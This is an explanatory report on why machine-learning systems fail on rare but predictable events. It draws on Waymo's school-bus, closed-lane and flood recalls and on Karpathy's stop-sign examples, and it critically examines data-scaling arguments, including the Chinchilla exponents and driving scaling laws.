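# Long-tail robustness in machine learning: why models fail on rare but predictable events

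## What is the long tail, and why is a stop sign in it?

Long-tail robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to behave correctly in situations it rarely encounters. Most systems do well in common situations because those fill their training data. They fail more often in rare ones, including some that any driver could have predicted, such as a stop sign that swings out from a school bus. Driverless cars are the main example in this report because they operate in public, encounter many kinds of rare situations, and can kill someone if they make a mistake.

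A machine-learning model is a program that relies on a very large number of adjustable values rather than rules written by hand. Engineers give it examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the values until the model's outputs come close to the right answers. Many models are now trained twice, first on a broad collection of data, such as images and text from the web (pretraining), and then on a smaller set for one task, such as driving (fine-tuning).

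In imitation learning, a model is trained to do what a human driver did in each recorded situation. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) identifies three weaknesses in this approach. First, good demonstrations are expensive to collect, and some contain poor driving. Second, a car that drifts slightly from the human's path soon reaches positions that no recording shows, and its errors then compound. Third, critical events are scarce in the recordings, which leaves the model fragile when one occurs.

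Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chip maker Qualcomm. A traffic-sign detector trained on recordings from 14 European countries scored 0.55 on them in average precision, a standard measure of detection that runs from 0 to 1. On Qualcomm's own recordings, from more than 60 countries, it scored 0.38. Further training on those recordings raised the score to 0.65. Both datasets came from the same arrangement of sensors, so a change of cameras does not explain the drop.

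An example can be rare without any distribution shift. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) explain the difference with street signs in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. If engineers train a model in one country and use it in another, the signs, languages and landscape change, and so does the distribution. Snow in Florida is part of Florida's own distribution but seldom occurs. A stop sign behind a branch is rare in the same way as snow in Florida, because training data from the streets where the model will be used may still contain hardly any examples.

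### From camera image to steering

The older way to build a driving system is a chain of separate stages. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect what passes between the stages, which makes faults easier to trace, but an error in an early stage carries through to the later ones. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one trained network that plans a path directly from sensor data.

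Tesla's 2021 system shows what the perception stage involves. In *Tesla AI day 2021*, a transcript of a company presentation, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, describes a network that turns images from eight cameras into a three-dimensional map of lane lines, curbs, signs, traffic lights and cars. It grew out of an earlier design in which a shared part of the network processed each image and separate branches, or "heads", handled different tasks. The outputs of these heads included stop signs. The team usually fine-tuned only the heads and retrained the whole network once in a while.

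Newer driving systems use vision-language-action models, which are pretrained on images and text from the web and then trained to output driving actions. The WorldBench Team's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes designs in which one such model does everything from those in which a slow model reasons about the scene and a fast planner drives.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines several of these ideas. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) so the car can react quickly. A second component, trained with Google's Gemini model and fine-tuned on driving data, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are physically clear, and this component can signal the car to turn around.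 A separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it.

Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing them, but Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Waymo competes with these companies, and the designs may differ less than the argument suggests. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the main difference is Waymo's extra component for quick reactions.

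Rare situations cause trouble in both designs. A chain of stages can handle a rare situation only if somebody thought of it and provided a category or rule for it. An end-to-end network needs no such rule, but its training data must contain the situation or something similar enough for the network to generalise.

### Two meanings of "long tail"

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a system meets. In a bar chart of everything a car meets, sorted by frequency, a few tall bars on the left would represent common situations such as following another car, waiting at a red light, and keeping in lane. The long tail would be the long row of very low bars to their right, including one for a mattress on the motorway and one for a police officer directing traffic against the lights.

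Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo estimated that share in *WOD-E2E*. To build a public dataset of difficult driving, they searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for situations such as construction zones, cut-ins, debris and special vehicles. The automatic search returned 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. At that rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter about four such miles. The figure gives the order of magnitude, but it depends on what Waymo's criteria and reviewers counted as difficult, and it covers only the places where Waymo collects data.

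A share that small barely affects an average. Engineers usually judge a model by its expected loss, which is its average error over the data. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a model can score well on this measure without handling rare but important conditions at all. A system could fail on every one of Waymo's difficult miles and still drive the other 99.97% without failing.

People also use "long tail" to mean rare events with extreme consequences. Statisticians describe the size of such outcomes with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase in both senses. Its examples include unusual stop signs and the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to one another and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

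"Long tail" can refer to many rare kinds of input or to events with extreme consequences, and the two problems call for different remedies. Engineers can reduce the first problem a little with each new kind of input they learn to handle. When consequences are extreme, one event can outweigh everything that came before it, so a long and good record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An unusual stop sign belongs mainly to the first problem. A car that misses one usually doesn't crash, and when it does, the damage is limited to one junction, although a fleet running the same software can repeat the mistake in every car. This report uses "long tail" only in the first sense.

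### Karpathy's stop signs

The stop sign became the standard illustration through two talks that Karpathy gave in 2020, at the ScaledML conference in February and the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition later that year. It seems the easiest object on the road to recognise because it is red, has eight sides and usually stands on a post at the right-hand edge. Karpathy showed many images from Tesla's cars in which one of these expectations failed or the sign did not mean "stop here now". In a summary of the second talk for the computer-vision company Roboflow (2020), Joseph Nelson sorted the images into four groups.

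The first group is partly hidden signs. Leaves or other objects cover part of the octagon, and the camera may get a clear view only when the car is already close. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the February talk, the engineers noticed the weakness when the box the software drew around a half-covered sign flickered on and off. Tesla then had its cars send back tens of thousands of similar images.

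Oddly mounted signs are in full view but not on a post, so a model that has come to rely on the post, the height or the roadside position loses part of its evidence. The obvious remedy, as for hidden signs, is more varied training images, because in both groups the correct answer is still "this is a stop sign, and it applies".

That stops being true when a sign has exceptions. A small plate under the octagon may read "except right turn", and the driver's duty then depends on where the car is going. Two cars can record identical images when one must stop and the other may proceed, so no label based on the image alone can be right for both.

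The last group is signs that apply only some of the time. Nelson gives three examples. The stop arm on a school bus orders traffic to halt only when it is extended, and driverless cars have since failed to handle these stop arms correctly. A sign on a swinging gate applies only while the gate is shut. Whether a road worker's handheld sign applies depends on which way it faces and whether the worker is using it or has tucked it under an arm.

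Karpathy's catalogue does not include how often each group occurs or how often Tesla's software failed on it. It is evidence only that a concept most people would call simple has many rare variants, and that a company with a large fleet kept finding them. Nelson doubts that even this collection covers them all. Karpathy said that a firm with a product in customers' hands is "forced to go through the long tail" and cannot stop at 95% of cases.

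### Seeing the octagon and knowing whether it applies

The last two groups show the difference between two tasks that a human driver performs in one glance. One is detection, which means determining whether there is a stop sign in the picture and where it is. The other is working out whether that sign applies to this car at this moment.

Lazar and colleagues build the separation into their system. Their detector looks for signs up to 200 metres away, where a sign may fill only 10 by 10 pixels. Other classifiers then estimate how much of each sign is hidden, whether it is readable, whether it forms part of a larger panel, and whether it is relevant to the car's path. To judge relevance, the system first drops signs that are too far from the area where the car can drive, signs more than 100 metres away (about 3.3 seconds at motorway speed), and signs that face the other way. A classifier then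 judges whether the content of each remaining sign applies to the car's course, since a speed limit, for example, may apply to only one lane.

The full system detected signs well in their tests, missing only 0.49% of those that human annotators had marked. Its relevance filters look weaker against the cases on Karpathy's list. A folded stop arm on a bus in the next lane can be close to the car, inside the drivable area and facing the camera, and so can an octagon printed on a pedestrian's shirt. Both would pass every geometric filter, so only the final classifier could reject them. None of the system's attributes records whether a sign is switched on, extended or in use.

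Once a system has interpreted a sign correctly, that information must still reach the planner, the part that chooses the car's path. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) tests this step in simulation, with rules for 34 kinds of traffic sign and an automatic check for violations of each. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of runs, although such planners can score well on the usual measures of driving quality. They had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores reflect how little of the traffic code a planner learns from general driving practice, not how often signs are misread. Adding the signs to one planner's input and fine-tuning it on journeys that obeyed them raised its rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. The benchmark omits signs that apply only under certain conditions, such as at particular hours or to particular types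 of vehicle. These signs are similar to those in the harder half of Karpathy's catalogue.

### The argument of 2021

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, used the stop sign to make a general argument about machine learning. They wrote that driverless cars struggle because some of the most basic concepts in the world are long-tailed. Their list of unusual stop signs overlaps with Karpathy's and extends it. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A driver should disregard one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, or one on an open gate, a shirt, the side of a bus or the raised arm of a toll booth.

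Their second step was to argue that existing massive datasets were not enough, even though a large enough collection would contain even the toll booth. Models trained with internet data and "petabytes of task-specific driving data" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) were still not robust to rare road situations. They concluded that systems must be unusually robust before anyone relies on them where rare events dominate. They also expected the problem to get harder, because future systems would work in settings broader and more connected than a road. For research, they recommended tests built around unusual and extreme events, new sources of rare training examples, and models that keep adapting after release. They wanted the tests to favour "wild" changes in the data over "mild" ones, a distinction explained in a later section.

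The first step has better support than the second, because anyone can check it by looking at the signs. The second is an empirical claim about what a given amount of data achieves, and the paper's only source for it is Tesla AI Day 2021, a company presentation that Elon Musk opened by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no failure rate and did not compare smaller and larger datasets, so their paper doesn't show whether more data was helping slowly or had stopped helping.

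The claim about petabytes could also have been correct when it was made but be out of date now, because driving systems have changed. The branching network that Karpathy described in 2021 learned its tasks from labelled camera images. By December 2025, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, was training on the data from those miles, and had added a component that uses Gemini's general knowledge specifically for rare scenes. Only the record of newer systems in rare situations can show whether the claim is out of date.

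## Which predictable situations do driverless cars still get wrong?

Since 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis have passed stopped school buses, driven into closed freeway lanes and started moving while police officers were holding back traffic. Learner drivers study all of these situations, and each has led to a US safety recall. The school-bus case has the fullest public record, because cameras on the buses filmed the cars and two federal agencies investigated.

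All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responded on 17 October by opening a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation.

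NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes what happened on 22 September. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, stopped, and then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to children who were getting off. It then turned left along the other side, past the extended stop arm. Nobody from Waymo was on board to intervene. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

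By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes of its school buses by Waymo's driverless cars since the start of the school year. The district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more passes. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, Education Week (2026) reported. Waymo refused Austin's request, which covered 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon.

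Waymo was already working on a correction, and gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. In October its engineers investigated a rise in how often the cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and found a software fault. On 30 October a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. Waymo installed the correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

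A week later Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused service as the district wanted, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December. It said that its behaviour around buses "should be better" and that the November update had already improved it meaningfully (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). It still would not suspend service during school hours (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

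Waymo filed a formal safety recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The remedy was a software update that didn't require a garage visit, and every car had received it more than three weeks before the filing.

### Why the cars stopped and then drove on

After a software update in 2025, a Waymo car could stop for a school bus, wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the path. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses. These features are usually sensible, since a taxi stopped in front of a city bus delays its passengers. Waymo told NHTSA that they had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. The update, which was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do.

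A car that behaves like this has detected the bus and begun to obey its signals. The fault lay in how the software ranked two rules, staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way. A change to how the software predicts other vehicles' behavior upset that ranking, although it had nothing to do with stop arms. The correction gives waiting for the signals priority over getting out of the way.

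Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, described the same behaviour, telling School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. A driver at a stop sign halts, checks and goes, but at a school bus the driver has to wait. Hafezizadeh added that some cars had not stopped at all. The fault Waymo identified might explain some of those cases, but not any in which the car never slowed. In the earliest event the company traced to the fault, the car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on without stopping.

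The fault may not have been the only cause. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but the Austin district alone had documented 19 passes by then. Part of that difference may come from comparing filmed passes with citations. However, Waymo's engineers began by investigating an increase in such passes, which implies that some had happened before the increase. The November update also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

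### Passes after the fix

Waymo said in a letter on 5 November that the update was in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyer complained that five passes had occurred since that letter. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites those five as a reason to doubt the fix. They are weak evidence against it, because Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, and some cars were still running the old software until then.

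That explanation does not work for the later violations. In December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district's total was 24. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises an article in The Verge, reports that Waymo cars passed school buses at least four times after the update, including once on 19 January when children were waiting to cross.

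Waymo called the December session a "collaborative data collection" on light patterns, in a statement quoted in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* by the safety engineer Philip Koopman. If the ranking of two rules had been the only problem, the company would have had little reason to record how the lights on different buses flash. The session suggests that Waymo's engineers also wanted to improve how the cars recognise the signals.

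A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, which supports that reading. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not regulate, published its preliminary findings in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped on a five-lane street just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo, with nobody inside, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

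The car then contacted remote assistance, the staff who answer questions from driverless cars when the software cannot determine what to do. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, received the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its arms were still out.

In this pass, the software sent the right question to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave that answer or what they could see. It is also unclear why the car needed help in daylight, with strobing lights and two stop signs in front of it. After receiving the answer, the software did not give its own view of the extended stop arms enough weight to keep the car where it was. This failure does not resemble the fault Waymo corrected in November, which made cars move off to get out of a bus's way. That correction may have worked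 as intended while the cars continued to pass buses for other reasons.

The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of this pass and of the similar ones in Austin. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query (RQ26006), which checks whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, and that it would look for the causes of those later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.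 Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix failed.

Having "most" of the incidents after the update is consistent with either a bad fix or a fairly good one. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the query, so the longer period could contain more incidents even if the cars had become much less likely to pass any given bus. But if NHTSA's total includes the 19 passes that Austin reported in November 2025, about 20 or more must have come later, far more than the handful that the district had reported by mid-January.

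### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo has defended its cars by claiming that the November update made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to BGR. In the statement that Koopman quotes, the company also said that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure covers driving in general, so it doesn't show how the cars behave around school buses.

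Human drivers set a low standard. Austin's school district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes of its buses a year by all vehicles, and now records a little over 7,000. Waymo's 24 passes look negligible next to that total. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

Waymo's 24 passes took place in roughly half a school year, so they should be compared with about 3,500 passes, of which they make up 0.7%. Whether that is high depends on what share of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus in Austin are Waymos. If the share is 1%, Waymos pass buses somewhat less often than other vehicles do, but if it is 0.1%, they do so about seven times as often.

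At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations that the company linked to its fault, or one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Hardly any of those miles included a stopped school bus, so the rate is almost no help in predicting what a car will do when it meets one.

A fair comparison would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a school bus with its signals on, and the same number for other vehicles on the same routes at the same hours. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, requires Waymo to state how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered. The bus cameras could provide the figure for other vehicles if somebody counted those that stopped as well as those that did not. Illegal passes would also have to be sorted by danger, because a driver who slips by as the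 arm begins to swing out and a car that waits and then drives past a child in the road each count as one violation.

St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, and other reporters carried Waymo's newer claim in November that it had received no citations over school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging, especially for Austin, where every district bus has cameras. But the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and an illegal pass leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it and the authorities act. The first event that Waymo traced to the 2025 fault led to no citation.

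### Construction zones, closed lanes and police officers

Driverless cars have repeatedly driven into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing for a recall of 3,871 vehicles, describes the first series of incidents. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures.

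On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active work area. Waymo gave NHTSA two causes, which could act separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also put a legitimate concern ahead of a more important one.

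Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and help remote assistants guide cars that had entered one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem recurred in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more did so on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three incidents happened even though Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo said that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

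The next day a Waymo car tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. The car went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country soon afterwards.

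On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed lanes, and for now the company is keeping the cars off freeways as the remedy. The other concerns intersections where a person is directing traffic. Cars there had again obeyed at first, stopping for police hand signals, but then driven on too early.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan argues that these cases are hard because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. When he first met a rolling roadblock, he did not know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police cars because the officers clearly did not want anyone to pass. His argument fits the roadblock well but the construction zones less so, since cones and ramp-closure signs are standard signals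 with fixed meanings.

BGR also mentions an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology that followed 58 incident reports. That number can't be used to rank Tesla against Waymo, because it is given without the number of opportunities for error. Also, a person at the wheel of a Tesla running driver-assistance software can brake before a mistake becomes a violation. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel, and cameras on the buses in Austin were filming them.

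### What the cases have in common

In nearly all of these situations, something temporary overrides what the road normally permits, such as cones closing a lane or an officer stopping traffic at a green light. A car that follows the usual rule will be right on almost every trip, so the evidence for an exception has to outweigh everything that favours moving. At the school buses, the cars often stopped for a few seconds and then drove on.

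Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 follows the same pattern, although no person had signaled the hazard. The software registered the danger but responded too weakly. When a car detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road, it could slow down without stopping, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026).

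Poor recognition still accounts for some of the failures. The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closures, and on 12 January the software needed help to determine whether a bus's signals were on. Better recognition would probably have prevented those mistakes, but it would have done little to stop a car that had identified a school bus and moved off because it calculated that it was itself in the way.

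The mistakes also came in groups. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Because Waymo's cars run largely the same software, a layout of cones that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Engineers can notice and reproduce a repeated error more easily, but a situation that is rare across the fleet can still produce several violations within hours in one place.

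Each correction addressed the cause Waymo had found, but similar incidents recurred. Cars passed school buses again after the November 2025 update. They entered closed freeway lanes in May, after the measures taken in April; in October, after the June recall; and on 9 November, three days after another update.

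## How far does more driving data reduce rare failures?

If a situation makes up a share p of all driving, developers must collect about 1/p examples to expect to see it once, or a million examples for a one-in-a-million situation. A collection of that size still has about a 37% chance of containing no instance, and developers need three times as many examples to be 95% sure of getting at least one. Waymo searched its logs and found roughly one difficult mile in 3,000, but that figure covers every kind of difficulty, so a single kind, such as a stop sign on a swinging gate, must be rarer.

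A network may need more than one example of a situation to learn it. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that the amount of data a network needs grows with the square of an event's rarity. Both work at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

### Signal and noise

Neural networks usually learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent. After each example or small batch, the algorithm slightly adjusts the network's values in the direction that would have brought its output closer to the recorded answer.

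Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training set in which 90% of the examples belong to one common kind and 10% to many rare kinds. The common kind has two equally good answers, such as overtaking a slow lorry or waiting behind it, but each recording shows only one. Every rare kind has a single correct answer.

To get one rare kind of example right, the network has to move its weights in a particular direction. Each update on such an example moves them that way. If the rare kind comes up with probability p at each update, this happens about pT times in T updates, which gives a signal of size about pT.

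The common examples also move the values. The network may already have learned that both answers are equally likely, but each recording still pulls it towards the answer that driver chose. These pulls partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so T of them add up to a drift of only about √T. If the inputs have d dimensions, a random pull has a size of only about 1/√d along any one direction, so the noise that interferes with the rare kind is about √(T/d).

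Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the rare kind reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1. Setting the ratio to 1 and squaring gives p²Td = 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d p²). For d = 1,000, the two requirements compare as follows.

| Frequency of the event (p) | Examples to see it once (1/p) | Examples to learn it (1/(d p²)) | Appearances by then |
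|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

With d set to 1,000 for illustration, an event that occurs once in a thousand examples takes as many examples to learn as to encounter once. Rarer events take more data to learn than to encounter, because they need more repetitions and each repetition takes longer to arrive. If every mile counted as one example, a fleet that drove two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, would encounter a one-in-a-million event about twice a week but take almost ten years to learn it. A larger d would shorten the learning time in proportion.

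### From one event to the whole tail

A car has to cope with many rare events, some rarer than others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind of event is proportional to 1/i^β. The closer β is to 1, the larger the share of driving made up of rare events.

Suppose that a network has learned every kind up to rank i and none after it. Its remaining error, ε, is the combined frequency of everything after rank i, which is proportional to i^(1−β). Reversing this relation shows how rare the last kind is that the network must learn to reach a given error: its frequency is proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting that in place of p gives

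T ≈ 1/(d · ε^(2β/(β−1)))

For β = 2, the exponent on ε is 4, so halving the error takes 2⁴, or 16, times as much data. For β = 1.25, the exponent is 10, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data, and reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as much.

Noise is only part of the reason that halving the error takes so much data. If seeing each kind once were enough, it would still take 4 times as much data for β = 2 and 32 times as much for β = 1.25. Noise squares these factors, to 16 and 1,024.

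### What the argument assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua sketch the derivation for a network with a single hidden layer and report no experiment to test it. They conjecture that deeper networks would do worse. Several of their assumptions make learning harder than it may be in practice.

The most important assumption is that the correct answer for each rare kind of event is unrelated to the answers for the others, so learning one never helps with the next. Real rare events share parts with one another and with common events. A network that has learned about stop signs and gates has already learned some of what it needs to handle a stop sign on a gate.

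The noise is also severe because 90% of the examples have a coin-flip answer. Much ordinary driving, such as staying in lane on an empty road, has one sensible action. Less ambiguity would reduce the amount of data needed, although the p² would remain. It is also doubtful that the noise keeps accumulating. In the post's finished network, separate neurons handle the rare kinds and stay off for common examples. Neurons that are off receive no updates, so common examples could no longer disturb them.

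T counts updates, so it equals the number of recordings only if the network sees each recording once. Developers often train on the same data several times, and *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that repeated recordings worked like new ones in training a model that generates driving video. The derivation also assumes that examples appear at their natural frequencies, but developers can show rare ones more often, as a later section discusses.

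Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a commercial interest. Their post ends with a link to Mobileye's own workaround, and they criticise a strategy that Mobileye's competitors follow, collecting more data for an end-to-end network. Their algebra is easy to check and correct under its assumptions, but it takes evidence to show whether real systems behave this way.

### The exponent in the Chinchilla law

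Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take their evidence from language models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. If error falls as T^−α, where T is the amount of data, a small α means that error falls slowly as data grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the "Chinchilla law" has an α below 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, reducing error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

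That isn't the exponent in the original work. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (piece of text), N is the number of parameters (adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens. The data exponent in this law is 0.28. The older law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) has a data exponent of about 0.095. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the two laws side by side. The Mobileye post seems to have attached the older number to the newer law.

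A hundredfold reduction takes 100^(1/α) times as much data. With the corrected exponent of 0.28, that is about 14 million times as much, which is still out of reach for most developers but nearly 13 orders of magnitude smaller than the post's figure. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports an exponent of 0.35 for a different collection of text, which would lower the factor to about 470,000.

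These numbers can't support much extrapolation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published formula did not describe the reconstructed data well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the same type of formula on training runs that used up to 50 times more computing power than the runs it was fitted to, and the formula predicted their results poorly.

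The exponent also applies only to the part of the loss above 1.69, the floor that no amount of data removes. At the 1.4 trillion tokens used for the Chinchilla model, the data term is about 0.16. Ten times as much text would cut it to about 0.09 but lower the total loss by only 4%. Progress measured by total loss would look very slow, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, but mostly because of the floor.

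Slow scaling in text may also have a different cause. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponents of small language models from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. Their predictions matched experiments without any adjustable constants, so the exponents alone are not evidence for the signal-to-noise explanation.

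### Measured scaling in driving

Driving models also have scaling laws, with exponents well above 0.1. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. They used an open-loop test, which compares the planned path with the human driver's recorded path. The error in the car's position three seconds ahead fell with an exponent of about 0.4, but it was levelling off towards a floor of just over half the error at 16 hours. The last doubling of the data reduced the error only from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, and they estimated that a further 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours.

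That floor is partly due to the network. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used up to four million recorded demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, from the carmaker Li Auto. Open-loop error fell by about 12% with each doubling of the data (an exponent of 0.188), and their fit included no floor.

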